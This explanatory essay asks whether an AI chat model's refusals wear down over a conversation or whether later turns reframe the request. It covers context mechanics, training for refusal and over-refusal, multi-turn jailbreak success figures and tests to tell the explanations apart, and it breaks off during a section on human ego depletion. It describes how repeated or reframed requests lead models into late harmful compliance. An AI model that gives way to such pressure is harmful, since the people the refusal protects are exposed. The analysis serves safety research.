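# Does an AI model's refusal wear down over a conversation, or does the conversation reframe the request?

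## How a chat model refuses and what it carries from turn to turn

Companies train chat models to refuse some requests, but a refusal does not always last. As a harmless example, suppose a bookshop instructs its chat model not to give away the endings of detective novels. At turn 1 (a turn is one user message and the model's reply), a customer asks who the murderer is in a certain novel, and the model declines. Over the next ten turns, the customer asks about the setting, the detective and the clues in the early chapters. The customer also asks about the murderer twice more, and the model declines both times. At turn 12, the customer repeats the first question word for word, and the model names the murderer.

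The case doesn't show why the model eventually complied. Declining three times may have made a fourth refusal less likely. Ten turns of detailed discussion of the plot may have made the customer seem to have finished the book, which would leave nothing to spoil. The length of the conversation or the number of attempts may also have mattered. A spoiler does little harm, but the same pattern occurs with dangerous requests. It is then a multi-turn failure, in which the model complies late in a conversation with a harmful request that it refuses when a user asks directly. To distinguish between the explanations, we need to know what the model can draw on at turn 12 that it lacked at turn 1.

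### From text to probabilities

A chat model handles text as tokens, which are short pieces such as a common word, part of a rare word or a punctuation mark. Reflection's model Beam has a vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens (Reflection Team, *Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026). The context is all the text the model reads before it writes its next reply, including its own earlier replies. Its maximum size is called the context window. *Context windows*, Anthropic's guide for Claude developers, likens the window to a "working memory", separate from the text the model learned from in training, and gives its size as up to a million tokens for Claude models. Beam's window is equally large.

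The model itself consists of weights, numbers that training sets and that then stay put. Beam has 501.3 billion, of which it uses 23.4 billion for any one token. Each token enters as a list of numbers and passes through a stack of layers, 52 in Beam's case, and each layer revises the list. The list at a given layer and a given token is an activation. Leaving out some details, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write the work of one layer as

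$$\tilde{x}_i = x_i + \mathrm{Attn}(x_{1:i}), \qquad x_i^{\text{next}} = \tilde{x}_i + \mathrm{MLP}(\tilde{x}_i)$$

where $x_i$ is the activation of the $i$-th token as it enters the layer. The first added term, attention, draws on that token and every token before it, and it is the only place where information moves between tokens. The second, a small network called a multilayer perceptron, works on one token's activation alone. The activation at the last word of a request can therefore carry traces of everything earlier in the context. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's activation into a probability for each token in the vocabulary, as a candidate for what comes next.

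A chat template lets this text predictor hold a conversation by adding markers that show where the user's message ends and the reply begins. The bookshop's instruction, the customer's questions and the model's refusals are all in one sequence of tokens.

### How training makes refusal likely

Nothing in that machinery is reserved for refusing. Developers first train the model to predict ordinary text, 23.8 trillion tokens of it for Beam, and then fine-tune it on requests paired with good replies. For some requests the good reply is a refusal. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the quantity that this fine-tuning minimises:

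$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

Here $x$ is the request, $y_t$ is the $t$-th token of the target reply, and $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ produces that token, given everything before it. Lowering the sum raises the probability of the target reply. If the target replies to harmful requests open with an apology, the model becomes likely to apologize after similar requests. According to figures the paper takes from Bianchi and colleagues (2023), a training set with about 5% refusals is often enough for a model to reply safely to about 95% of toxic prompts.

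Reflection trained a separate "teacher" model for safety and alignment, then passed its behaviour on to Beam. Safety examples made up 1.6% of the teacher's fine-tuning data. A model given Reflection's safety policy wrote the reasoning and answers for these examples, and the developers removed the policy before training on the result. In some examples, earlier turns already contained harmful content, and the developers trained the teacher only on the last reply, which was a refusal.

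Reinforcement learning came next. The teacher wrote replies, another language model judged them, and training made the approved kind more likely. The judge approved replies that answered harmless requests and replies that refused harmful ones or pivoted away from them. In multi-turn tasks it also read the earlier conversation, though most tasks were single-turn. This stage raised refusal of harmful requests by 8.3% in relative terms and cut compliance with harmless ones by 10.5%. Passing the behaviour on to Beam then undid much of both changes. The *Beam Model Technical Report* reports that the released model refuses or pivots on 88.9% of harmful requests and complies with 81.5% of harmless ones. Training gives a model a tendency to refuse that is strong for some requests and weak for others, and developers trade off complying with harmful requests against refusing harmless ones.

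The wording of a request can affect whether a model refuses it, even without any earlier conversation. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes two requests to OpenAI's o3 model for the same technical information about a material common in fireworks. The model answered the neutrally phrased request in full and refused the one that sounded slightly more malicious. A single pair of prompts doesn't show how often this happens, but it does show that wording can matter when there is no earlier refusal to wear down.

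OpenAI has since moved away from all-or-nothing refusals. For GPT-5, Yuan and colleagues trained the model to give three kinds of reply: a direct answer, a "safe-completion" that stays general and leaves out operational detail, and a refusal that offers an alternative. The reward in reinforcement learning is the product $r = h \cdot s$, where $h$ scores helpfulness and $s$ scores safety, each from 0 to 1. A fully unsafe reply gets zero however useful it is. If a curt refusal scores 1 for safety and 0.2 for helpfulness, and a careful general answer scores 1 and 0.7, the general answer gets more than three times the reward. With a model trained like this, the reply at turn 12 may be neither a refusal nor what the user asked for, which makes refusals harder to count.

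### What happens at each turn

When the bookshop's customer sends the twelfth message, the application adds it to the end of the conversation so far and sends the whole text to the model. *PATTON* (2026), an engineering paper on the hardware that runs such models, writes the input at turn $N+1$ as $q_1 r_1 q_2 r_2 \dots q_N r_N q_{N+1}$, with $q$ for the user's messages and $r$ for the replies. Hu, Ma and colleagues (2026) explain in *SwiftCache* that language models have no memory mechanism of their own, so a chat is a series of separate requests, each of which repeats the conversation so far. OpenAI's developer documentation calls each request "independent and stateless".

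Reprocessing the whole conversation at every turn would be slow, so servers store the intermediate results of attention (the "keys and values" of each token at each layer) and reuse them. Hu and colleagues found that, on a collection of real chats, this reuse cut the wait for the first token of a reply from 0.72 to 0.11 seconds.

Fatigue cannot ordinarily build up in this store. As long as the earlier text is unchanged and new text is added only at the end, the stored numbers match those the model would compute by rereading the whole text, apart from rounding. *KV-LTM* (2026) calls this prefix-exact reuse and distinguishes it from methods that splice or reposition stored pieces, which can change the computation. OpenAI's prompt caching is prefix-exact, so if an early token changes, the store no longer matches from that token onward.

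The software then samples a reply one token at a time. It draws a token according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the context, and runs the model again for the next token until the reply is complete. The same context can therefore produce a refusal one time and an answer another, so Yuan and colleagues collected four replies to each prompt and graded each separately. Other researchers always take the most likely token, a setting known as greedy decoding or temperature 0, which removes most of the randomness. But if the first word determines whether a reply is a refusal, greedy decoding produces a refusal whether the chance of refusing is 95% or 55%, so a gradual weakening doesn't show until that chance falls below 50%.

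The model's weights are the same at turn 12 as at turn 1. A company may train a later model on its users' chats, but that doesn't affect the conversation in progress. The first refusal can therefore affect the twelfth reply only through the context. If someone copied the full context of the bookshop chat, eleven finished turns and the new question, into a fresh session, the model would compute the same probabilities as in the original. A long argument tires the person having it more than someone who reads the transcript, but a chat model given the transcript is in the same state as one that had the conversation.

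### What else enters the context, and what drops out

The model's context also includes text that does not appear on the screen. OpenAI's caching guide lists a hidden system message, descriptions of available tools and the developer's instructions, all placed before the conversation. According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, the context can also include material from past chats, saved memories, the user's standing instructions, files, and connected apps such as Gmail. OpenAI's *Dreaming* (2026) describes how ChatGPT's memory grew from a list of saved notes in April 2024 to a background process that builds a picture of the user from many conversations. When a user retries a refused request in a new chat, the context may therefore include traces of the old one. ChatGPT offers temporary chats without personalisation, although OpenAI may still make limited use of safety-relevant context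 in rare, high-risk situations.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", a dedicated mechanism for that last use. A specially trained model writes these short factual notes about earlier warning signs, and ChatGPT can draw on them for a limited time. OpenAI argues that a request that looks ordinary by itself can mean something else after signs of distress or harmful intent. On internal tests built from hard cases, updates to policy and training improved safe replies by 50% in long conversations about suicide and self-harm, and by 16% in those about harming others. Here the earlier turns make the model more cautious, the opposite of their effect in the bookshop example.

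Text also leaves the context. Many models write out reasoning, usually hidden from the user, before they reply. Anthropic's system normally strips the reasoning of earlier turns, so at turn 12 a Claude model's context would include its refusal from turn 1 but not the reasoning behind it. Some OpenAI models can carry earlier reasoning forward. When a conversation outgrows the window, the system may drop the oldest material first. A passage from OpenAI's reference manual, quoted in the developer forum thread *Conversations API*, describes an automatic setting that does this, though the default is to return an error. Another option is compaction, which replaces older turns with a condensed version. OpenAI's condensed version is not meant for people to read. Either step may alter or remove the first refusal.

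This hardly matters in an ordinary chat. Only 1% of the sessions that Hu and colleagues examined ran past 56,000 tokens, a small fraction of a million-token window. It matters more for agents, which are models that work through long tasks with tools. Some Claude models receive a running count of the tokens they have left, so the remaining room in the window is the one thing in a conversation that visibly decreases. Anthropic describes the count as an aid for planning long tasks and does not connect it to refusals.

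### Counting failures

The refusal rate is the share of requests that a model declines, and the compliance rate is the share it carries out. Both are hard to interpret without knowing which requests the model received, because declining a harmless request is also an error. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026) call this error over-refusal in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*. An example is declining to translate a sentence because its wording is violent.

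The simplest way to detect a refusal is to search for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry". Arditi and colleagues did this, but a phrase search doesn't measure whether the rest of the reply is harmful, so they also used a second model, Llama Guard 2, to classify each reply as safe or unsafe. Maskey and colleagues used GPT-4o to sort replies into direct answers, direct refusals and indirect refusals.

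A model can have a low attack success rate even if it rarely refuses explicitly. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) reports that attacks on one system, DrugAgent, succeeded 1.3% of the time on average, while a keyword search found explicit refusals in only 8.7% of replies. Roughly nine in ten replies were therefore neither successful attacks nor explicit refusals. A refusal rate that falls over a conversation is weak evidence of harm until someone has checked what the model wrote instead of refusing.

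Failures in conversations can also be counted in two ways, by turn or by the number of conversations that contain at least one. *TAF-MED* (Jamil and Schmitt, 2026) uses both. It tested eight models on 500 scripted medical conversations of three turns each. The user describes a serious illness, plans to treat it without a doctor and asks for guidance on medication, then asks two follow-up questions with the same aim. Every model received the same user messages and kept its own earlier replies in the context. GPT-4o judged all 12,000 replies, and on a sample of 400 conversations its labels agreed with those of two physicians 94.3% of the time.

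| Measure in Jamil and Schmitt | Result |
|---|---|
| Unsafe replies at turn 1 | 26.4% |
| Unsafe replies at turn 2 | 63.0% |
| Unsafe replies at turn 3 | 53.1% |
| Conversations with an unsafe reply at any turn | 71.6% |
| Conversations with a safe first reply and an unsafe one later | 61.4% of those that began safely |

The failure rate per turn rose and then fell. The cumulative rate cannot fall, because a conversation that has failed once still counts as a failure even if the model recovers, as it did in 495 of the 2,521 conversations that were unsafe at turn 2. The cumulative rate also rises when the model's behaviour stays the same. With a constant 5% chance of failure at each turn, 46% of twelve-turn conversations would contain at least one failure ($1 - 0.95^{12}$). In the medical conversations, three independent chances at the observed rates would have produced a failure in 87% of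 conversations, but the actual figure was 71.6%. Failures were concentrated in some of the conversations, which is unsurprising when the models differed so much. Gemini 2.5 Pro later gave an unsafe reply in 96.2% of the conversations it had begun safely, compared with 24.4% for Grok 4.3.

The jump at turn 2 coincided with a change in wording. The follow-ups posed the question as a matter of education, as a hypothetical, or on behalf of a third person. The jump looks like a refusal giving way, and Jamil and Schmitt describe it as collapse, but these figures cannot show whether the later turn or the new wording caused it.

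*BLINDSPOT* (2026), a test for models that use tools over long tasks, comes closer to the bookshop case by reporting the share of runs that end in unsafe completion after the model at first refuses a safety-critical request. Claude Opus 4.6 refused at first in 76% of runs, and 8% of those refusals later failed, compared with 60% of Mistral Large 3's initial refusals. How often a model refuses at first is a poor guide to how well its refusals hold. This measure still gives a model more chances to fail in longer runs, so a clean comparison would place the identical request at turn 12 of one conversation and turn 1 of a fresh one, and sample each many times.

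If a chat model refuses a request at turn 1 but complies with it at turn 12, refusing may have made it less able to refuse again, whatever the earlier requests were about. Alternatively, the conversation may have changed what the request appeared to be, so that the same weights and trained tendency produced a different reply.

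## The two explanations and what each predicts

Depletion is the explanation that each refusal lowers a model's capacity to refuse again, whatever the requests were about. Suppose a bookshop's model refuses three times to name the murderer in a novel, then does so. This result fits depletion, but depletion also predicts that three refusals to write a customer's school essay would have weakened the model just as much. If only refusals to spoil that novel had any effect, the topic would matter, and depletion would not explain why.

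Reinterpretation is the explanation that the policy stays the same while the context changes what the model takes the request to be. The policy is the model's whole mapping from situations to chances of refusing. In symbols,

$$P(\text{refuse} \mid C) = g(z(C))$$

where $C$ is the context, $z(C)$ is the model's reading of the request in that context (what the words refer to, who is asking, what the answer is for), and $g$ turns that reading into a chance of refusing. Under reinterpretation, $z$ changes over the conversation and $g$ does not.

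This definition can easily become untestable, because everything a model does depends on its context, so any change in behaviour could count as a "new reading of the request". The explanation is testable only if $z$ is about the request and can be measured separately from the refusals, for instance by asking judges how harmful the request looks in that context. If refusals become rarer while the request looks just as harmful, reinterpretation is wrong for that case.

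Two simpler explanations need neither idea. The first, dilution, is that more text of any kind weakens the influence of safety-relevant text or training. The bookshop's instruction not to spoil endings is at the top of the context, and by turn 12 there may be thousands of words between it and the customer's question. If dilution is right, ten turns about gardening would have weakened the instruction as much as ten turns about the plot. *Cognitive Fatigue in Autoregressive Transformers* (2026) uses the potentially misleading term "cognitive fatigue" for a decline within a single run of a model. One of its three signals is how far the model's attention to the prompt has decayed. This decline can happen without any refusal, so this report counts it as dilution.

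The independent-retries explanation is that each attempt has the same small chance of success, so repeated attempts eventually produce one. Models do respond differently to identical requests. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, 20 times each, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests got more than one kind of reply (refusal, partial answer or compliance). Each run contained only the request, so earlier refusals can't have caused the variation.

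The chance varied widely across requests, though. Larsen calls a request unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 replies fall in the same category. By that standard, 89% of the copyright-related requests were unstable, while none of the 15 self-harm requests were. Retrying can explain a failure only where the model already had some chance of complying.

### One formula for all four

The four explanations are easier to compare in log-odds. If $p$ is the chance that the model refuses, the log-odds of refusal are $\ell = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. A value of 0 means an even chance, 3 means about 95%, and −1 means about 27%. A simple formula then covers all four explanations:

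$$\ell = \ell_0 - b\,k - c\,n + s$$

Here $\ell_0$ is the log-odds of refusing the request in a fresh conversation, $k$ is the number of refusals already in the context, $n$ is the amount of earlier text, and $s$ is the shift from a new reading of the request. Depletion is the claim that $b$ is greater than zero, and dilution is the claim that $c$ is greater than zero. Reinterpretation is the claim that the change comes from $s$, which is negative when the conversation makes the request look more innocent and positive when it makes it look worse. If all three terms are zero, independent retries are the only explanation left.

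Real models may not simply add these terms together, but the formula shows that more than one explanation can hold at once and that they are easy to confuse. Each refused attempt raises $k$, adds text to $n$, and may also change $s$, because someone who has asked four times looks different from someone who has asked once.

### A worked example

Suppose a user makes the same request up to twenty times and stops when the model complies.

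Suppose that, under depletion, the log-odds of refusal start at 3 and fall by 0.3 with each refusal. The chance of refusal is about 95% at the first attempt and 50% after ten refusals, when the log-odds reach 0.

Under reinterpretation, the log-odds of refusal stay at 3 for ten attempts, however often the model refuses. Then the user sends one message that changes the apparent purpose of the request. The log-odds drop to −1, and the chance of refusal falls to 27%.

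If retries are independent, earlier turns have no effect, and every attempt has a 5% chance of success. The chance of at least one success in twenty attempts is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64%.

For each explanation, the table gives the chance that the model complies at each attempt, given that it has refused all the earlier ones, and the chance that it has complied at least once by then.

| Attempt | Depletion: this try | Depletion: by now | Reinterpretation: this try | Reinterpretation: by now | Retries: this try | Retries: by now |
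|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 14% | 37% | 5% | 22% | 5% | 23% |
| 10 | 43% | 90% | 5% | 38% | 5% | 40% |
| 11 | 50% | 95% | 73% | 83% | 5% | 43% |
| 20 | 94% | over 99% | 73% | over 99% | 5% | 64% |

The cumulative success rate rises under all three, so the rise is almost no evidence about the cause. Researchers sometimes draw stronger conclusions from it. *AutoAdv* (2025) reports that attacks succeeded 35% of the time with one turn and 86% with five, and attributes this partly to extended interactions that "erode" the model's defences. But five independent tries, each with a 35% chance of success, would succeed at least once 88% of the time, so those two figures are no evidence of erosion.

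The chance at each separate attempt is more informative. It climbs gradually under depletion, jumps once under reinterpretation, and stays flat under independent retries. (Dilution looks just like depletion here if every attempt adds about the same amount of text.)

Averaging across conversations can hide even this difference. Suppose reinterpretation is correct, but the decisive message comes at different points in different conversations, so that a tenth of them shift before attempt 2, another tenth before attempt 3, and so on up to attempt 11. The average chance of refusal then falls by about 7 percentage points per attempt. On a graph this looks like gradual wear, even though the chance of refusal drops suddenly in each conversation. To tell the two explanations apart, a researcher has to follow individual conversations and sample many replies at each point.

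Mixing requests that have different chances of success causes the opposite problem, making the model look as if it were getting firmer. If half the requests have a 10% chance of success at each try and half have none, the average chance on the first try is still 5%. But only 44% of the requests succeed within twenty tries, compared with 64% when every request has the same chance. The vulnerable requests drop out as they succeed, so the average chance of success falls among those that remain.

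### What repeated asking adds

Two studies have tried to separate the effect of repeated attempts from the effect of the conversation's content. Li, Wulianghai and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, found that repeating a refused request with slight rewording raised compliance by 2 to 6 percentage points across four models, while a conversation of comparable length that led up to the request raised it by 39 to 62 points. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, found that a tight cap on attempts cut the measured success of some methods by up to 36 points but barely changed it for others.

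The small gain from plain repetition counts against depletion, which predicts that repetition should wear a model down. It also counts against the simplest version of independent retries. Llama-3, one of the models Li and colleagues tested, complied with 34% of direct requests. If every request had that same chance on each try, a single retry would have raised the total to 56%, but all the retries together raised it to only 37%. Perhaps the chances of compliance were concentrated in a minority of requests, as in Larsen's data. Or perhaps a refusal in the context made the next refusal more likely, which would cancel some of the gain from trying again.

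### Why a model has no hidden reserve

The literal version of depletion involves a reserve, some quantity that falls each time the model refuses and that it needs in order to refuse again. The argument against such a reserve has four premises:

1. The weights do not change during a conversation.
2. Given the weights, the probabilities for the next reply depend only on the context.
3. The software that samples a reply adds chance, but its random numbers do not depend on how often the model has refused.
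4. If refusing uses something up, each refusal must leave a trace that can affect later replies.

Given the first three premises, a refusal leaves nothing behind except text in the context. So anything that gets "used up" must be something the model computes from that text each time it replies.

The second premise holds as long as "context" covers everything the model reads, including hidden text. Hardware introduces small rounding differences, which are probably one reason 5% to 12% of Larsen's requests got varying verdicts even at temperature 0. But these differences do not build up from one refusal to the next.

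Someone could insert ten refusals that the model never wrote into the conversation history as its own replies. They would affect the next reply exactly as if the model had written them, but they could not reduce a reserve that is lowered only by the act of refusing.

Research on the internal activity of Claude Sonnet 4.5 fits this picture. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had the model write short stories in which characters feel each of 171 emotions, then averaged the activations for each emotion to get a direction that represents it. These directions tracked whichever emotion was relevant at each point in a text, and the researchers found no evidence of an emotional state that persisted in the model's activity from one point to the next. The model could still keep track of how a character felt, because attention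 lets it look back at the earlier text. If a model has anything like weariness, it would presumably work the same way.

### What the argument leaves open

Fixed weights do not guarantee a fixed rate of refusal. A model can follow a fixed rule whose result depends on $k$, the number of refusals in the context, such as $\ell = 3 - 0.3k$. Every premise above is true of such a model, yet each refusal makes the next one less likely.

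Training could produce a rule like this without anyone intending it. The text that models learn from includes many people who say no several times and then give in. If a developer's own training data contained many chats like that, the model could learn that a fourth request usually succeeds. The architecture does not determine the sign of $b$, so training could also make it negative. A model that has seen many consistent speakers may treat three refusals as good evidence that a fourth is coming.

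A learned rule of this kind would satisfy the definition of depletion, as long as refusals on any topic counted. It would still differ from ego depletion, the psychological hypothesis behind the term, which holds that acts of self-control draw on one limited resource and that rest restores it. A pause would have no effect on the model, but deleting the old refusals from the context would immediately restore its tendency to refuse. A developer could also train the rule away.

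Memory and truncation are consistent with the argument, though they can look like exceptions. Saved notes can carry the effects of a refusal into a new chat, but the model receives them as text, which the second premise covers.

The learned rule and the literal reserve predict different effects from truncation. If the application drops an old refusal from a long conversation, $k$ falls by one and a model with the learned rule refuses more firmly, but deleting text would not refill a real reserve. Truncation can also imitate depletion. If the application drops the bookshop's instruction about spoilers, the model will start to give endings away, and someone who sees only the chat window might conclude that it had worn down. Anyone testing depletion therefore has to record the text the model received.

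### Imitated fatigue

A model might also refuse less because it imitates worn-down people. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) give the best-developed reason to take this seriously in *The Persona Selection Model*. They argue that a model learns to simulate many characters while learning to predict text, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. The assistant keeps many human habits that nobody trained into it on purpose. Marks and colleagues point out that Claude models express distress when users keep asking for harmful content, and say they know of nothing in Claude's training that directly rewards this.

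A human character who has refused nine times may well be tired of refusing. Sofroniew and colleagues write that models presumably learn a concept of fatigue from human text, as they do with emotions. They also showed that emotion concepts can affect a model's choices. They asked Claude to choose between pairs of activities and turned the choices into chess-style ratings. Artificially strengthening the "blissful" direction while the model read about an activity raised that activity's rating by 212 points on average, while strengthening "hostile" lowered it by 303. An imitated state such as fatigue could therefore change behaviour, but they did not test fatigue, and they note that assistants rarely express human states other than emotions outside role-play.

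The closest thing to a direct test is an experiment in *Does overwork make agents Marxist?*, by aleximas. The researchers ran 3,680 sessions with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model played "Worker C" on a team of four and had to summarise a technical document. In half the sessions, a manager accepted the work quickly and gave clear feedback. In the other half, the manager rejected adequate work through five or six rounds without explaining what was wrong. The models then answered a survey of political attitudes. After the repeated rejections, their answers showed less faith in the system they worked under, a shift of about 2% to 5% on a seven-point scale. Unequal pay and a curt manager had no large effect.

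The effect disappears with a new context window, as the argument from fixed weights implies. In a smaller follow-up, the researchers asked models to write notes for future instances of themselves. New sessions that began with notes from the grinding condition showed some of the same shift, even though the work in those sessions was easy. The notes rarely mentioned politics but nearly always described the working conditions. aleximas suggests that the models adopt the persona of people who do such work.

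That is decent evidence that a tedious history can change how a model describes itself and its situation, but weak evidence about refusals, because the models answered a survey and nobody asked them for anything harmful. They also showed signs of realising that they were in an experiment.

A similar, earlier case is a reason for caution. In December 2023, users complained that ChatGPT had become lazy, and some guessed that it had learned from its training text that people slow down before the holidays. According to Semafor's *Is ChatGPT getting lazier over the holidays?*, one developer found that the model gave answers about 5% shorter when told it was December than when told it was May. The explanation remained unproven, and CIO Dive noted that some users had trouble reproducing the effect.

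Models don't automatically take on human limits, even when asked to. In *Artificial Effort*, Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026) gave 23 models eight tasks that economists use to measure human effort, such as adding numbers and counting the zeros in a grid. Neither telling the models to behave like human participants nor promising them payment made a detectable difference to their accuracy. This suggests that models need more than an instruction to act human before they imitate human weakness. Each run was separate, so the study didn't test whether fatigue builds up within one conversation.

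Imitated fatigue counts as depletion only if the refusals themselves cause it. If a model gives in because the user has pleaded, complained and insulted it, and the conversation now resembles one in which a person would give in, the cause is the user's behavior. Ten short refusals on ten unrelated subjects, each accepted politely, would not have this effect, but under depletion they should weaken the model as much as any other ten refusals.

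The remaining version of depletion is therefore a claim about a rule the model has learned. Under this rule, putting more refusals into the context would make the next refusal less likely, even if the request, its apparent purpose and the length of the context stayed the same. Nothing in the design of these models rules this out, so only experiments can show whether it happens.

### When a stated purpose should change the answer

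Reinterpreting a request can be the right response to new information, though sometimes it means the model has been fooled. Suppose the bookshop's customer mentions at turn 8 that she finished the novel last night and wants to talk about the ending with her reading group. The bookshop's rule exists to protect people who haven't read the book, so a model that still declined at turn 12 would be applying the rule to someone it wasn't meant to protect.

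Even a very small model can respond to purpose in this way. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) reports an exploratory test of 24 requests on Qwen2.5-1.5B, which refused 33% when the stated purpose was benign, 62% when no purpose was stated and 71% when the purpose was harmful.

The difficulty is that a model usually can't check what a user tells it. How much this matters depends on the stakes. Let $q$ be the probability that the innocent purpose is real, $B$ the benefit of answering if it is, and $H$ the harm of answering if it isn't. Answering is worthwhile on balance when $qB > (1-q)H$, which means

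$$q > \frac{H}{B+H}$$

If spoiling the novel would do twice as much harm as discussing the ending would do good, the model should answer once it is more than 67% sure that the customer has finished the book. Her saying so is probably enough. If the possible harm is a thousand times the benefit, the model needs to be more than 99.9% sure, and one unverifiable sentence can't justify that much confidence. The same message can therefore justify answering some requests but not others.

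When a multi-turn failure comes from reinterpretation, the model was right to take the conversation into account but gave weak evidence too much weight for the harm at stake. If refusals wore down instead, developers would want the model to ignore how often it had already refused. Ignoring the conversation would be a poor fix for reinterpretation, because the model would also turn away the customer who has finished her book and miss the warning signs that OpenAI's safety summaries are meant to preserve.

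### Six tests

Researchers can tell the two explanations apart by keeping the final request the same, changing one thing about the context, and sampling many replies. The table gives the effect of each change on the chance that the model refuses that request.

| Test | Depletion | Reinterpretation | Dilution | Independent retries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An unrelated earlier refusal | Refusal weakens | No change | Same effect as any text of that length | No change |
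| Neutral filler of equal length | No change | No change | Refusal weakens | No change |
| The same content in one message | Full strength, with no earlier refusals | As weak as in the conversation | As weak as in the conversation | No change |
| Reordered turns | No change | Changes if the order affects how the request reads | No change if the rules stay in place | No change |
| A fresh conversation | Full strength | Full strength | Full strength | Same as late in the old conversation |
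| A reminder of the rules | Stays weak | Stays weak if the request still seems to be allowed | Refusal recovers | No change beyond the reminder's usual effect |

The unrelated refusal is the most direct test of depletion. The comparison should be a context of the same length in which the model answers a harmless question, since otherwise dilution could produce the same result. The refused request must also reveal nothing about the user. If someone asks how to hurt a neighbour and then asks which garden chemicals are toxic, the earlier exchange makes the later question look worse, and this reinterpretation would mask any depletion. A refusal to write a school essay would be a better choice.

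Putting everything the user said into one message separates the two main explanations most clearly. In the bookshop case, the opening message would contain the customer's remarks about the plot, the news that she has finished the book, and then the question about the murderer. Depletion predicts a firm refusal, because the model has not yet refused anything. Reinterpretation predicts the same answer as at turn 12, because the request looks the same. The message has to leave out the old refusals, because a model might treat quoted refusals much like its own, and the test would then no longer distinguish the two explanations.

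Reordering works as a test because the same sentences can mean different things in a different order. A customer who writes "I'm on chapter three" and later "I've just finished it" has read the book. If the two remarks are swapped, she seems to have started it again or to have been dishonest the first time. Reordering keeps the number of refusals and the amount of text the same, so a difference in the refusal rate would count against depletion and dilution as complete explanations. Finding no difference would be less informative, since many conversations mean much the same in any order.

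Retrying a request in a fresh conversation mainly tests the independent-retries explanation, the only one of the four that predicts no difference between turn 1 and turn 12. The other three all predict that the model will be more likely to refuse in the new chat than at turn 12. People often take a renewed refusal to mean that the model has "recovered" from the old chat. But the new chat removes the earlier refusals, the extra text and the misleading framing all at once, so the refusal doesn't show which of them mattered.

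A reminder of the rules can raise the refusal rate in any conversation, so researchers should add the same reminder to a fresh conversation and compare the two increases. The wording of the reminder also matters. "Do not reveal endings" mostly restores the influence of the original instruction. "Do not reveal endings, even to customers who say they have finished the book" also tells the model what to do about the purpose it has inferred, so a recovery after that reminder would fit both reinterpretation and dilution.

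Small effects are hard to detect when the model already refuses almost every time. In the worked example, one earlier refusal lowers the chance of the next from 95.3% to 93.7%. A researcher would need about 3,400 replies per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the 5% significance level. A researcher could use fewer replies by choosing a borderline request that the model refuses half the time. The same loss of 0.3 in log-odds then lowers the rate from 50% to 43%, and about 700 replies per condition are enough. Another option is to put ten unrelated refusals in the context instead of one. The rate would then fall from 95% to 50%, and a few dozen replies would be enough.

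## Does self-control run down in people?

Ego depletion is the hypothesis that self-control draws on one limited resource. Self-control here means stopping oneself from doing what one would otherwise do, such as eating cake or giving up on a dull task. The hypothesis began as a claim about people and temptation. In *Ego Depletion*, Baumeister, Bratslavsky and colleagues (1998) likened the resource to strength or energy.

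The theory's bold claim is that every kind of self-control draws on a single supply, so that resisting a cake makes it harder to keep working at a geometry puzzle. To test this, researchers randomly assign people either to a task that needs self-control or to a similar one that needs little. Everyone then does the same second task, which needs a different kind of self-control. If people do worse after the demanding task, that task apparently used up something that the second one also needed.

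### The radish experiment

In the best-known version, 67 psychology students skipped a meal and came to what they thought was a taste study. The laboratory smelled of freshly baked chocolate chip cookies. A table held a stack of cookies and chocolates and a bowl of radishes. Some students had to eat two or three radishes and leave the chocolate alone. Others ate the chocolate, and a control group skipped the food. The experimenter left the room and watched through a one-way mirror. Nobody in the radish group cheated, though a few picked up cookies to sniff them.

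The students then tried to trace geometric figures without lifting the pencil or going over a line twice. Neither test figure had a solution. Students could ring a bell to give up, and the experimenter timed how long each one worked, up to a limit of 30 minutes.

| Group | Minutes before giving up | Attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Radishes | 8.35 | 19.4 |
| Chocolate | 18.90 | 34.3 |
| No food | 20.86 | 32.8 |

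Baumeister and his colleagues set out three models of self-control. If self-control is a skill, using it once should make little difference to the next use. If it is a body of knowledge that has to be activated, the first use should make the second easier. If it works like energy, the first use should make the second harder, and they found that it did.

The argument depends on a complete list of models, and the list left out an obvious one. Students who had just eaten radishes to please a stranger may have felt that they had done enough and given up sooner, even though nothing had run out. It is also sensible to abandon an impossible puzzle, so Baumeister and colleagues ran another experiment with anagrams that people could solve. Students who had stifled their feelings during a film solved fewer of them. In another experiment, students who freely chose to give a speech about tuition fees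 gave up on the tracing puzzles after about 14 minutes, while those who had no choice lasted 23. The researchers concluded that making choices uses the same resource as resisting temptation.

### What the published studies left out

Psychologists often express such gaps as $d$, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores. The gap between the radish and chocolate groups is about 1.8, which is very large. In 2010 Hagger, Wood, Stiff and Chatzisarantis pooled 198 published comparisons and found an average $d$ of 0.62. With an effect of that size, a randomly chosen person from the control group would outperform a randomly chosen depleted person about 67% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

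An average of published studies is misleading if researchers and journals don't publish the studies that found no significant effect. With 20 people in each group, a difference is statistically significant at the usual 5% level only if $d$ is at least about 0.64. With 200 in each group, 0.20 is enough. If only significant results are published, the small studies that appear will show large effects whether or not the effect exists.

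This leaves a trace, because the reported effects grow as the studies get smaller. One method of correction fits the line

$$d_i = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\mathrm{SE}_i$$

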